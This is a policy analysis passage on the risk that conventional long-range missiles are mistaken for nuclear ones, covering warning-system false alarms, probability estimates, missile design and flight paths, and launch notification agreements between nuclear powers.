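The United States also keeps the option of launching its nuclear missiles before incoming ones land, known as launch under attack. George W. Bush, as a presidential candidate, criticised keeping so many weapons on high alert, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, neither changed the posture as president.

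### The National Research Council's case for patience

The National Research Council's committee divided the ambiguity problem by the conventional missile's destination. If the target was in a third country, Russian crews would probably work out within a few minutes that the missile was not coming to Russia. Commanders might raise the readiness of their sensors and command centres, but the committee saw no danger in that, because the readiness of the weapons would not change and officers would watch events more closely.

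The committee then considered what would happen if Russian leaders mistakenly believed that a small nuclear attack was under way. It concluded that they would still have every reason to wait, because a few missiles could not seriously weaken Russia's ability to retaliate later. It thought this would hold even if Russia planned to launch under a major attack, or feared that the small strike was meant to blind its warning system.

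A strike on Russia or China itself worried the committee more. Such a strike could happen only at a time of very serious tension, perhaps during fighting. The committee still considered overreaction extremely unlikely, but found it hard to imagine a target in either country worth the risk. It judged the overall risks "sufficiently low and manageable" that they were no reason to forgo the weapon, though a president might sometimes have to decide against using it.

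Bunn and Manzo (2011), in *Conventional Prompt Global Strike*, a National Defense University paper, found this persuasive. They added that Russia and China both have, or are building, nuclear forces that could survive an American first strike, so their leaders can wait for an ambiguous launch to land before deciding how to respond. They also cited Sugden, who questioned the committee's reasoning, and the analyst Joshua Pollack, who thought it understated the risk of nuclear escalation.

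Events have weakened two of the committee's assumptions. It expected relations with Russia and China to stay less tense than in the Cold War "for the foreseeable future". It also thought a nuclear power was unlikely to adopt a policy of answering conventional strikes on critical targets with nuclear weapons. Russia's 2020 doctrine came close to such a policy by allowing nuclear use after an attack of any kind on facilities whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. For those targets, proof that the warhead was conventional might not prevent a nuclear reply.

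### Estimating the odds that a missile is nuclear

The sensors do not change the odds that a warhead is nuclear, so officers have to estimate those odds by combining what they believed before the launch with the number of missiles and the state of relations between the two countries.

Suppose Russian crews receive an alarm of an attack on Russia. The alarm could be false (caused by a sensor fault, a research rocket or a missile bound for another country), or it could be caused by a conventional strike or a nuclear attack. In calm years, officers might expect 9,989 of every 10,000 alarms to be false, 10 to come from conventional strikes and 1 from a nuclear attack. During a war with the United States, they might expect 6,000 to be false, 3,000 to come from conventional strikes and 1,000 from nuclear attacks.

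Nearly all peacetime alarms are probably harmless. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) reported that from 1977 to 1983 American warning centres held between 43 and 255 conferences a year at the lowest level of concern, and zero or two a year at the next level.

Suppose the alarm shows a single missile. Officers might expect that in half of harmless alarms and half of conventional strikes, but in only one in twenty nuclear attacks, because a nuclear attacker would normally fire many missiles to destroy Russia's silos. Multiplying each starting number by the matching chance gives the first two rows of the table. The other two rows show how the numbers change if radars then confirm that the missile is real and will land in Russia.

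| Situation | No attack on Russia | Conventional strike | Nuclear attack | Chance that it is nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, one missile | 4,994.5 | 5 | 0.05 | 1 in 100,000 |
| War, one missile | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50 | 1 in 91 |
| Calm, radars confirm | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | 1 in 101 |
| War, radars confirm | 0 | 1,500 | 50 | 1 in 31 |

Before the radars report, the officers consider a nuclear attack about a thousand times more likely than they would without the war, although the alarm is identical. Confirmation raises their estimate further because it rules out the harmless explanations but cannot distinguish a conventional attack from a nuclear one. This limits the committee's claim that only partial information is dangerous, since good tracking reassures the officers if the missile is headed elsewhere but increases their alarm if it is headed for Russia.

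If officers believed that half of all nuclear attacks, rather than one in twenty, would open with a single missile, perhaps one aimed at the leadership, the chance in the last row would rise from 1 in 31 to 1 in 4.

A leader also has to weigh the cost of each mistake. Launching makes sense only if:

P(nuclear) / P(not nuclear) > cost of a mistaken launch / cost of waiting if the missile is nuclear

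If the chance that the warhead is nuclear is 1 in 31, launching is the better choice only if waiting during a real nuclear attack would be more than thirty times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. For a single missile, it is nowhere near that bad. Launching does not stop the incoming warhead, and one missile cannot destroy the Russian arsenal, so waiting is better even if the leader is certain that the warhead is nuclear. This is the committee's argument in another form, and it seems right for Russia facing a single missile.

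The argument weakens as the number of missiles grows. Suppose radars confirm dozens of missiles heading for Russia during the war, and officers expect a salvo of that size in a quarter of nuclear attacks but only one conventional strike in a hundred. The chance of a nuclear attack would then be 89%. If cheap missiles made such salvos as common in conventional strikes as in nuclear attacks, the chance would fall to 25%. But leaders would face such salvos more often, and each time they might think they could lose most of their silo missiles by waiting.

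### Accidents in the chain of command

This calculation covers only a leader's deliberate choice, so it leaves out the accidental chain of steps that Podvig feared in 2006. He was answering the programme's supporters two years before the committee's report, but his objection also applies to the committee's argument.

In his longer article of the same year, Podvig explained why a misread warning is the hardest kind of accident to catch. An unauthorised launch or a broken component would probably produce an unusual sequence of events, which designers can build the system to block. After a misread warning, every part of the system works as it would in a real attack, so the sequence looks normal.

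Coincidences can make a harmless event look worse. Podvig noted that on 11 September 2001, Russian bombers were exercising in the direction of the United States and the American air defence command had planned an exercise about a Soviet bomber attack. One of the fighter pilots who took off that morning admitted first suspecting a Russian cruise missile.

The committee accepted that an unexpected launch might set off "a chain of unintended and supposedly impossible reactions". It differed from Podvig mainly in proposing to give Russia more information, which he argued could increase the danger. Russian officers had watched their warning system decay and learned to doubt it. American officers trust theirs, so although false alarms are less likely in the United States, officers there are also less likely to question one. Podvig feared that repairing the Russian system would raise officers' confidence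 faster than its reliability, and recommended taking early warning out of the launch decision altogether.

Known accidents suggest that such chains do start, and that people have stopped them. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, one division obeyed and all the others recognised the mistake. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran training data through the live computer to impress a visiting party official. This sent the General Staff an alarm of a missile attack from China, which the early-warning army's command centre cancelled about seven minutes before the supposed impact. On the American side, Blair recalled an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

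Podvig's later work makes his 2006 scenario less alarming, at least in peacetime. If Russian forces still need a preliminary command and then a nuclear explosion before anyone can order a launch, an automatic step early in the chain cannot cause a launch by itself. A crisis is more dangerous because leaders might already have put the forces on higher alert, and Podvig thinks Russia could then try to launch on warning.

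### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

Both sides of this debate cite the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of January 1995. The evidence on both incidents is thin. Podvig describes documents on Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system's computer reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the satellite pictures showed no missiles. Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that a system only nine months into full service was not yet reliable. He reported the alarm as false.

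The autumn of 1983 was tense, with the United States preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Podvig disputed the popular account that Petrov's report prevented a nuclear war (*Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983*, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2022). He argued that at least three levels of command stood above Petrov's, and that the most the General Staff and political leaders could have done on a satellite alarm was to issue the preliminary command. He still praised Petrov's courage and accepted that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

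Petrov reasoned from the political situation and the number of missiles, much as an officer would in the example above. A small conventional strike on Russia would put his successors in a harder position, because the low number would still be reassuring but the pictures would show real missiles.

On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket toward the North Pole from its northern range at Andøya. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the site and climbed to about 1,500 km. The Russian radar at Olenegorsk detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message probably never reached the radar's operators.

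President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his Cheget terminal during the incident. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source with knowledge of the system confirmed that the terminals were switched on, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Podvig adds that no account of the incident suggests that anyone issued a preliminary command.

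Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, took a much darker view of the incident. They printed a "timeline for a catastrophe", labelled as an extrapolation from the actual events, in which Russian officials had minutes to decide on retaliation. The committee, which relied on the Russian spokesmen's later account, found the incident reassuring. The incident supports the committee's view of the final decision but counts against its expectation that familiarity would prevent alarms. Andøya was a known launch site and Norway had given notice, but the alarm apparently still reached a command centre in Moscow.

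### Would an opponent believe in a small nuclear strike?

In 2018 the Trump administration proposed a new nuclear warhead for the Trident, the W76-2, as a limited response if Russia used a small nuclear weapon in a regional war. The United States needs an opponent to believe that this warhead is a small one, rather than that it is not nuclear, as with a conventional missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Low-Yield, Submarine-Launched Nuclear Warhead* (2021), the standard W76 has a yield of around 100 kilotons and the new version probably less than 10. The Navy had begun deploying the W76-2 by February 2020.

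Vipin Narang, then a political scientist at MIT, argued in *The Discrimination Problem* (2018) that no early-warning system could tell the new warhead from the old ones. A Trident can carry eight warheads of 455 kilotons each, about 3.6 megatons in all, so an opponent that detected one missile would have to assume the worst and respond as if to a full-scale attack. It might also doubt its own sensors and suspect that many more missiles were on the way.

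In *Discrimination Details Matter* (2018), Austin Long, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, replied that the problem already existed. Britain draws its Tridents from the same pool of missiles as the United States and had carried a low-yield warhead on some of them for decades. Long also thought that Narang had the wrong number of warheads per missile. The United States had 240 deployed Tridents, and eight warheads on each would make 1,920, well above the New START limit of 1,550 for all strategic forces. Most missiles therefore carried five or fewer, and Russian inspectors could check the number. Long acknowledged that they could do so only while the treaty lasted, and that no inspector could verify a warhead's yield.

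Long's figures matter less than what an opponent would gain by launching early. Narang pointed out that a wrong guess could cost millions of lives, but launching before impact would not save those people, only the weapons and commanders that the incoming missile might destroy. Eight warheads could not disarm Russia, though they might disarm North Korea, which Narang considered the clearest case. His point about doubtful sensors is more troubling in Russia's case, because a leader who suspects many unseen missiles may not be reassured by seeing only one.

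General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, sided with the committee. Asked in the Senate how Russia would react to one or two Tridents, he said it would recognise that its existence was not at stake. He added that he would recommend holding fire if the United States were the target, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top US commander says he would not recommend an immediate response* (2018). The Cipher Brief's *What Does Another Nuclear Warhead Do* called the answer surprising and asked whether any senior American official had ever said publicly that the country would absorb a nuclear strike before responding. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, contradicted Hyten's assumption in April 2020, saying that Russia would treat any attack with American submarine-launched missiles as nuclear, whatever their characteristics, and as grounds for retaliation, TASS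 reported.

The new warhead also makes the launch of a conventional missile harder to interpret. In the example above, a single missile was reassuring because few nuclear attacks would begin with one. The United States has now announced a reason to fire just one or two nuclear Tridents, so Russian officers have grounds to raise the one-in-twenty figure. If the Navy revived the conventional Trident, its launch would look the same as that limited nuclear strike. If Russia waited for the warhead to explode, a conventional one would not meet Khromov's condition for a launch order, but even the smallest nuclear one would.

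## Changing the missile, its base and its flight path

A leader who detects a launch of unknown payload usually does best to wait, and waiting is easier with some reason to think the warhead is conventional. The 2006 Trident plan provided no such reason, because the missile, the submarine and the flight path were all shared with the nuclear force. American planners have proposed making conventional missiles look different by launching them from separate bases, giving them different boosters, shortening their range or sending them along different paths. The Congressional Research Service notes that such changes work only if a rival can observe the difference and believes that it means a different warhead.

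### A separate base

In 2004 the Air Force told Congress that it could put conventional long-range missiles at bases with "no nuclear capability or association", such as Vandenberg, on the California coast. Vandenberg housed no nuclear-armed missiles and lacked the equipment to store or handle nuclear warheads. The nearest American nuclear silos are about 1,500 km inland, far enough for a warning satellite to tell the two places apart easily, so a Russian crew could check the launch point within a minute or two.

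The crew would then have to trust that nobody had brought a nuclear warhead to Vandenberg, in California. The Congressional Research Service points out that technicians could change a warhead fairly quickly, and no satellite would record it. The Air Force also regularly test-fires the Minuteman III, its nuclear land-based missile, from Vandenberg with dummy warheads, so Russian officers know the base for harmless launches of a nuclear missile.

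A missile in California also needs nearly global range. Many likely targets lie south of Russia and China, and the shortest route to them crosses the Arctic and then one of those countries, so for many minutes the missile would seem to be heading for Russia or China. Acton (2013), in *Debating Conventional Prompt Global Strike*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, adds that a president could move a ship into view during a crisis to show resolve, but could not do so with such a missile.

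Butterworth (2015), in *Minuteman for the Joint Fight*, proposed converting the whole Minuteman force instead of adding a few conventional missiles beside it. If all American land-based long-range missiles carried conventional warheads, their base and flight path would no longer matter. The United States would give up 400 deployed nuclear warheads, about a quarter of the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed. The missiles could stay in their old silos at first, but they would drop their spent stages on American territory when launched, so he suggested building new silos on the coast. Butterworth also wanted to keep the option of putting the nuclear warheads back, and argued that the United States could not do so quickly or secretly. Russian planners would have to accept that argument for hundreds of missiles in silos that had held nuclear weapons for decades, which would take more trust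 than accepting a handful of missiles at Vandenberg. The United States has not adopted the proposal.

### A different booster

A new booster gives a rival the earliest clue, because satellites can often distinguish one booster's burn from another's. Dark Eagle and the Navy's missile share a two-stage booster, so a satellite should record one dip in brightness, while a three-stage Trident produces two. The Congressional Research Service expects Russia's warning system to notice a booster that had never been used in the nuclear force.

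The crew learns that the missile is new, but not that it is conventional. The National Research Council's committee warned that no "bright line" separates nuclear from conventional systems at long range. A rival may also misidentify the first few launches, as Ukraine did with Russia's Oreshnik, but each test it observes makes the booster easier to recognise.

The Air Force's own candidate in those years, the Conventional Strike Missile, would have had only part of this advantage. Bunn and Manzo describe it as a glider on the Minotaur IV, a modified intercontinental missile. It would have had a separate base and an unusual flight path, but the Minotaur IV reuses motors from the Peacekeeper, which carried nuclear warheads for nearly two decades.

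A new booster takes time and money. Bush administration officials favoured the conventional Trident because it was the quickest and cheapest option, built mostly from existing technology. The Army did not declare Dark Eagle, with its new booster, fully fielded until 2026. The price per missile is less surprising. *Employment of Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (Olguin, 2014), a Sandia National Laboratories paper, cites a 2006 Congressional Budget Office estimate of $26 million for the Army's earlier glider, excluding development. That is a little over $40 million in today's money, compared with the nearly $50 million that GAO now reports for a CPS missile.

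### A shorter range

A short-range missile cannot hit distant countries, so their leaders have no reason to fear it. A Dark Eagle fired from Guam could reach Shanghai but not Moscow, and a Russian crew that had identified the booster could immediately rule out Moscow as the target. Of the four changes, limiting the missile's range is the only one that reduces destination ambiguity.

Judging what a missile can reach from its launch site depends on knowing its range, which outsiders learn mostly from what officials choose to say. Reports used to give Dark Eagle a range of about 2,800 km. General Lozano later said it was 2,175 miles, or 3,500 km, according to FPRI. The new figure increased the estimated area the missile could threaten from any launch site by more than half. Jeffrey Lewis, who modelled the missile for FPRI's article, thinks the figure probably allows for some turns, so the missile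 might fly farther on a straight course.

A missile with a shorter range also has to be based closer to its targets, on a ship or on an ally's land, which gives countries near the launch site less warning. Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II missiles that the United States put in West Germany in the 1980s for this reason. A missile launched from a submarine could also be mistaken for a nuclear one. Acton noted that sea-based conventional missiles would probably operate in the same waters as nuclear ones, and a satellite that detects a plume over the open ocean cannot identify the kind of vessel that fired. The Virginia-class submarines that will carry CPS do not carry nuclear ballistic missiles, but the Navy is developing a nuclear cruise missile for them.

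### Flying lower

The Air Force planned to keep the Conventional Strike Missile below 500,000 feet, about 150 km, on what it called a depressed trajectory. No nuclear missile on its normal course to Russia or China stays that low, so radar operators would see the difference. The Navy still says its weapon flies a "depressed boost-glide trajectory".

A missile flies lower if its motors leave it on a flatter course. A minimum-energy warhead bound for a target 10,000 km away is climbing at 22.5 degrees above the horizontal when the motors stop, at about 7.2 km per second. To cover the same distance without rising above 150 km, it has to leave at about 3 degrees and 7.7 km per second. It then arrives after some 22 minutes instead of 32, because it takes a shorter route at a higher speed. A missile that cannot supply the extra half kilometre per second loses range instead. At 7.2 km per second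 under the same ceiling, it comes down after only about 5,600 km. (These figures ignore the air, as the earlier ones did.)

A rocket that tilted over early would push through dense air at high speed, which could overload it. The CIA memorandum *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), on Soviet submarine missiles, described a gentler method in which the missile climbs steeply until it is above most of the atmosphere, then points its nose down so that the remaining thrust bends its path toward the horizontal.

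*Depressed Trajectory SLBMs* (Gronlund and Wright, 1992) modelled both methods for a Trident II flying 1,850 km. On the standard path, the missile peaked at 450 km and took 12.5 minutes. When it tilted early, it peaked at 60 km and took 7.1 minutes, but its body had to withstand far higher forces. With the late turn, it could peak at 150 km and take 7.4 minutes, under forces similar to those of an ordinary long-range flight. The Air Force later chose a height of 150 km, which gives almost all the saving in time.

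A flatter flight path is harder on the warhead than on the rocket. The warhead re-enters at 5 to 10 degrees instead of about 40, so it spends longer in the atmosphere. The total heating is about the same but lasts longer, and Gronlund and Wright estimated that the heat shield might have to be two to four times as thick. They also estimated that the Trident's error along its line of flight would grow from about 130 metres on a standard shot of 7,400 km to between 800 and 1,300 metres on a much shorter shot that peaks at 150 km.

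An error of a kilometre hardly matters if a nuclear warhead is aimed at parked bombers, the targets that worried Gronlund and Wright. Analysts usually assumed that American bombers on alert needed 7 to 10 minutes after a submarine launch to get into the air, and that the United States needed about 10 minutes to fire its land-based missiles in reply. A missile that arrived in 7.4 minutes could strike before either happened. Gronlund and Wright did not think either side could disarm the other this way, since submarines at sea would survive, but they feared that the threatened country would commit itself to launching on warning and give its leaders even less time to decide.

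They therefore proposed a ban on testing submarine missiles on low paths, along with bans on faster boosters and on warheads that can manoeuvre. The ban on low-path tests would have been fairly easy to check. Ten years earlier, the CIA had been highly confident that it would detect any such Soviet tests and recognise their purpose. It had seen none, and thought that the Soviet missiles would need new guidance, fire-control computers and warheads to fly such a path.

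The conventional strike programme later adopted both the low path and the manoeuvring warhead. Its planners chose the low path to avoid resembling a standard nuclear attack, but specialists associated that path with a nuclear surprise attack. A low path does not rule out a nuclear Trident either. Gronlund and Wright found that existing submarine missiles could already fly such a path to a range of about 2,000 km, and perhaps 3,000, without a new booster.

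### How a low path shortens warning

A radar beam travels in an almost straight line while the Earth's surface curves away beneath it, so a low object stays hidden for longer. Draw a line from the Earth's centre to the radar, of length R, and another from the centre to the missile, of length R + h, where h is the missile's height. At the moment the missile comes over the horizon, the beam meets the first line at a right angle. The cosine of the angle between the two lines is then R / (R + h), and the distance along the ground is

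distance = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

With R at 6,371 km, an altitude of 1,200 km gives an angle of 0.571 radians and a distance of about 3,640 km. An altitude of 150 km gives 0.215 radians and about 1,370 km. If both missiles travel at 6 km per second, a radar beside the target would detect the high one about ten minutes before impact and the low one less than four minutes before. The formula ignores a ballistic warhead's descent, but ten minutes is close to the eleven minutes from the fuller calculation for a 10,000 km flight.

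Radar warning four minutes before impact comes too late for a leader who wants confirmation before launching silo missiles, since Blair's timetable allows about ten minutes between a decision and the last silo launch. Russian leaders could wait for the missile to land or act on satellite data alone. The lost minutes matter little if they still follow the Soviet rule of waiting for a nuclear explosion. But if they intend to launch on warning, the low flight path removes the radar check that might have prevented a mistake.

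A glider flies lower still, and at an assumed height of 50 km, a radar would detect it only within about 800 km. Olguin gives the Army's earlier glider a speed of Mach 8, roughly 2.5 km per second, so it would cover that distance in a little over five minutes. Radars whose beams do not reach down to the horizon would have less time.

### The case for the conventional Trident

In 2010 Obama administration officials argued that a glider would reduce the risk of a mistaken nuclear response. They said it would follow a ballistic path for less than half its flight, unlike a nuclear missile, and could steer around Russia instead of flying over it. Bunn and Manzo replied a year later that the older Trident plan was safer in the most important respect, because Russian officers could quickly tell whether the missile was headed for Russia.

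They argue that neither weapon lets an observer verify the warhead. An officer may recognise the glider's launch site and path, but has only the American government's word that it never carries a nuclear weapon. But the Trident's target can be calculated. A Bush administration official had told the Senate that Russia's system could predict a ballistic missile's aim point to within tens of miles. If the target is a terrorist camp in a third country, Russian leaders know that they are not under attack and may also infer that the warhead is conventional, because few people would expect a nuclear strike on a camp. With a glider, they might not know until the end of its flight whether it was heading for one of their missile bases.

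A conventional Trident would have counted against New START's limits, but in the American view a glider would not, because it was not ballistic for most of its flight. Bunn and Manzo thought the United States could fit 24 to 28 conventional Tridents under the limits without cutting the nuclear force it wanted.

By Olguin's figures, the Army's earlier glider design, with a range of 5,600 to 8,000 km, could end up 1,900 to 2,700 km to one side of its original heading, so its destination can be uncertain. These distances assume that a glider can move sideways by a third of its range, and are not test results.

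Acton also rejected the administration's argument. Satellites would detect the glider's launch, but it would then fly too low for early-warning radars to follow, so its course would be unpredictable and unobservable, which "tend[s] to exacerbate all forms of ambiguity". In *Silver Bullet* (2013), a longer study, Acton concluded that warhead ambiguity would be a less serious danger in a war with Russia or China than destination ambiguity, target ambiguity or the chance that a government would use its weapons early for fear of losing them. Butterworth suspected that members of Congress preferred gliders because they opposed any weapon of this kind, not because they expected Russia or China to worry less about one that they could not track.

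Bunn and Manzo's case also has limits. It assumes that the observer has working satellites and radars, and it covers only strikes on third countries. If the Trident is heading for Russia, an accurate forecast makes Russian officers more alarmed, as the worked example in the previous section showed. The missile would also be the same type that would carry a nuclear attack.

Acton listed six features that would lower the risk of escalation: separate deployment areas, distinguishable paths, boosters without a nuclear association, predictable paths, paths that a rival can observe in mid-flight, and small numbers. No design had all six. The table covers the first five, combining predictable and observable paths.

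| Design | Launch area separate from nuclear missiles | Booster with no nuclear past | Path unlike a standard nuclear missile's | Rival can track it and predict its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Trident | No | No | No | Yes |
| Conventional Strike Missile at Vandenberg | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| New sea-based ballistic missile with a steerable warhead | No | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Dark Eagle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
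| Navy's CPS on submarines | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The third design received the least attention. The Pentagon considered it around 2013, with a range of perhaps 3,500 km. It would fly as an ordinary ballistic missile and steer only after re-entering the atmosphere, so the correction would be too small to leave doubt about which country was the target. Acton expected it to be cheaper than the gliders, quicker to develop and less likely to fail technically. Radars would detect it early, which makes it safer but also gives the target time to move or take cover. Military planners' desire for surprise therefore conflicts with diplomats' desire for Russia to see where the missile is going, and the Pentagon chose the glider.

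### Dark Eagle in Jordan

Central Command has requested Dark Eagle, but the United States has not publicly granted the request. FPRI examined how these changes would work if the missile were deployed at a base in Jordan.

The base and the booster would pass the test, because Jordan has no nuclear missiles and no nuclear missile has used Dark Eagle's booster. The shorter range would not help, however. The missile cannot reach Moscow from Guam, but Jordan is about 2,650 km from Moscow, which is within the missile's range by some 850 km.

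The low path would make Russia dependent on very few radars. An ordinary ballistic missile on that route would rise to nearly 600 km, and a radar near Moscow could follow it for most of its flight. A glider at 50 km would stay below that radar's horizon until the last 800 km, leaving about five minutes of warning at Mach 8. The Armavir station in southern Russia lies about 1,500 km from Jordan, close to the route. If it were working, it could detect the glider after roughly 750 km, with more than twelve minutes left. According to FPRI, only one of Armavir's two radars covers launches from Jordan, and that radar seems to have suffered the worst of the Ukrainian drone damage in 2024. A launch from Saudi Arabia would be in view of three radars, the two at Armavir and one at Orsk.

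Jordan does have one advantage over other sites in the region. Tehran lies to the east-north-east of it and Moscow almost due north. On Olguin's ratio, a glider with a range of 3,500 km could move about 1,200 km sideways, which is far too little to reach Moscow after a launch towards Tehran. A Russian crew with a good satellite record of the launch could therefore rule out an attack on Moscow within minutes. From Qatar, Tehran and the bomber base at Engels lie in the same direction. Planners can reduce destination ambiguity through their choice of host country, even when the missile cannot be tracked, if they check which cities lie beyond the target.

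FPRI was more concerned with what the missile could do from Jordan in a war with Russia. It could strike the leadership in Moscow with little warning, and it could reach silo fields such as Kozelsk and Tatishchevo and the bases of mobile intercontinental missiles at Teykovo, Yoshkar-Ola and Vypolzovo. FPRI thought the mobile launchers were more likely targets than the silos, because a fast and accurate missile has the best chance of destroying a launcher before it moves. From Turkey, Dark Eagle might also reach the submarine bases around Murmansk.

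Proof that a missile was conventional would do little to ease these fears if it could still kill Russia's leaders or destroy its mobile launchers. FPRI worried that Russian leaders who feared for their own lives might escalate earlier and further in a European war. But it also cautioned against exaggerating the change, because the United States can already hit all these targets with bombers or other missiles, and Russia had expected Dark Eagle in Germany. The eight missiles of the first batch could threaten a headquarters or a few launchers, but not Russia's ability to retaliate.

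### Gliders on both sides

A gliding path was a useful sign of a conventional warhead until December 2019, when Russia put into service Avangard, a nuclear-armed glider on an intercontinental missile. China has deployed the DF-17, a shorter-range missile with a glider. It is usually described as conventional, but analysts disagree about whether it could also carry a nuclear warhead. The United States says its own gliders are conventional only.

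A Russian officer can therefore still learn something from an American missile's flight path, but only as much as the officer trusts that American policy. In the wartime example, a single confirmed missile heading for Russia had a 1 in 31 chance of being nuclear. If the officer learns that the missile is gliding, and thinks a nuclear attacker would be only a tenth as likely as a conventional one to use a glider, the earlier rule for weighing evidence lowers the chance to 1 in 301. An officer who suspects that the Americans have secretly armed gliders with nuclear warheads, as Russia has done openly, and who thinks both kinds of attacker are equally likely to use one, learns nothing from the glide and stays at 1 in 31.

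A low, fast missile heading for Moscow also looks like an attempt to kill the leadership before a larger nuclear attack. If the officer therefore expects half of all nuclear attacks, instead of one in twenty, to open with a single missile, the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 4 before the officer considers the flight path. Treating the glider as a sign of a conventional warhead, with the same factor of ten, only brings the chance back to 1 in 31. These invented numbers illustrate how a path that reassures an officer about the warhead can also raise the officer's fear of a surprise attack enough to cancel the reassurance.

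American officers have less information when the missile is Russian or Chinese. Butterworth predicted in 2015 that the United States might soon face destination ambiguity itself if Russian and Chinese work on gliders succeeded. That work has since succeeded. An American crew that detected a glider on an unfamiliar Chinese booster would not know where the glider would land and could not tell from its path whether the warhead was nuclear.

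## Announcing a launch in advance

Even if the United States gives a conventional missile its own base, booster and flight path, a Russian officer will still have to rely on American policy for assurance that the warhead is not nuclear. Washington could also tell Moscow about each launch in advance. Governments have exchanged such launch notifications for decades, nearly always about tests. Announcing a real strike is more awkward, because the message may warn the target and the recipient has good reason to suspect a lie.

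### What the message contains

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where translators and specialists exchange the messages that arms agreements require. On 31 May 1988 their ministers signed an agreement on missile launches. Negotiators had discussed the idea for years, but the Soviet side accepted a separate agreement only two days before the signing, according to the White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988).

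Each side must announce any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Hawaii, describes the rules in detail. For a missile fired from land, the sender must give the precise launch area. For one fired from a submarine, a general area of ocean is enough, so the notice does not reveal the vessel's position. The sender also gives the coordinates of the impact area, or of several areas if the missile carries several warheads. A notice is valid for four days, and the sender can delay the launch within that time without sending another.

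The staff at the receiving centre then have to pass the notice to the officers who run the satellites and radars, so that they can compare the plume's position and the predicted impact with the announcement. Norway had announced its 1995 research rocket launch, but the notice probably never reached the crew at Olenegorsk.

The 1988 agreement does not require the sender to state what the missile carries. The negotiators had little reason to require this, since both countries built these missiles for nuclear war and launched them only as tests. START I, the 1991 arms reduction treaty, required notices to include the type of missile and the radio frequencies it would use to broadcast its flight data, but those requirements lapsed in December 2009.

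Governments separately warn pilots and ships' captains which stretch of air or sea to avoid and when, usually without mentioning a missile. China issues these warnings regularly, and outside analysts often work out from them that a test is coming.

### Who notifies whom

| Arrangement | Launches covered | Minimum notice | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement, 1988 | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours | In force |
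| US–Russian memorandum, December 2000 | Ballistic missiles that fly over 500 km and rise above 500 km; space rockets | 24 hours | Never took effect |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | No fixed period | Voluntary |
| India–Pakistan agreement, 2005 | Flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 72 hours | In force |
| Russia–China agreement, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with a range over 2,000 km fired in listed directions; space rockets | 24 hours | In force until December 2030 |

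More than 140 states subscribe to the Hague Code, but China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan do not. Subscribers promise to announce the class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The direction helps a radar crew less than an impact area would. Russia sent notices from 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States began in 2010, but promised notices only for "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*, and did not make clear which launches it would leave out. Subscribers keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well they comply.

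China's agreement with Russia is stricter. Russia wanted the agreement because China fires most of its intercontinental test missiles north or north-east, toward Russian territory. Each side must announce covered launches at least a day ahead, confirm them within 48 hours afterwards, and say if it plans to fire several missiles within an hour. But each side may now skip the advance notice for two launches a year, so a Russian officer who detects an unannounced Chinese missile cannot conclude that something is wrong.

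China has no such agreement with the United States. A 2014 memorandum between the two defence ministries covers notification of "major military activities", but it is voluntary and lists no activity that either side must announce. In September 2024 China notified Washington and several other governments before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980. Alberque and colleagues saw this as a hopeful precedent.

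China again gave notice before its next Pacific test, a submarine launch on 6 July 2026. A State Department official complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and lacked detail (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test*, 2026). At a disarmament conference in Geneva in August, an American representative said that China had given two hours' notice at most and had not told every country concerned (China Military, *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification*, 2026). China had broken no agreement, and its ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that it had not joined the Hague Code and had given notice out of goodwill (Global Times, *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'*, 2026).

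Alberque and colleagues give several reasons for China's reluctance. A rival that knows the date and impact area can send ships and aircraft to record the test, a problem they call "intelligence cueing". Regular notices could also show how China tests and operates its road-mobile missiles, which it protects by hiding.

### The shared warning centre that never opened

In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share what their early-warning systems detected. In a June 2000 memorandum, the two countries planned a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together round the clock. They would exchange the time, place and direction of each launch detected, the class of missile, and the predicted time and place of impact. The centre would start with long-range missiles and later add those with ranges down to 500 km.

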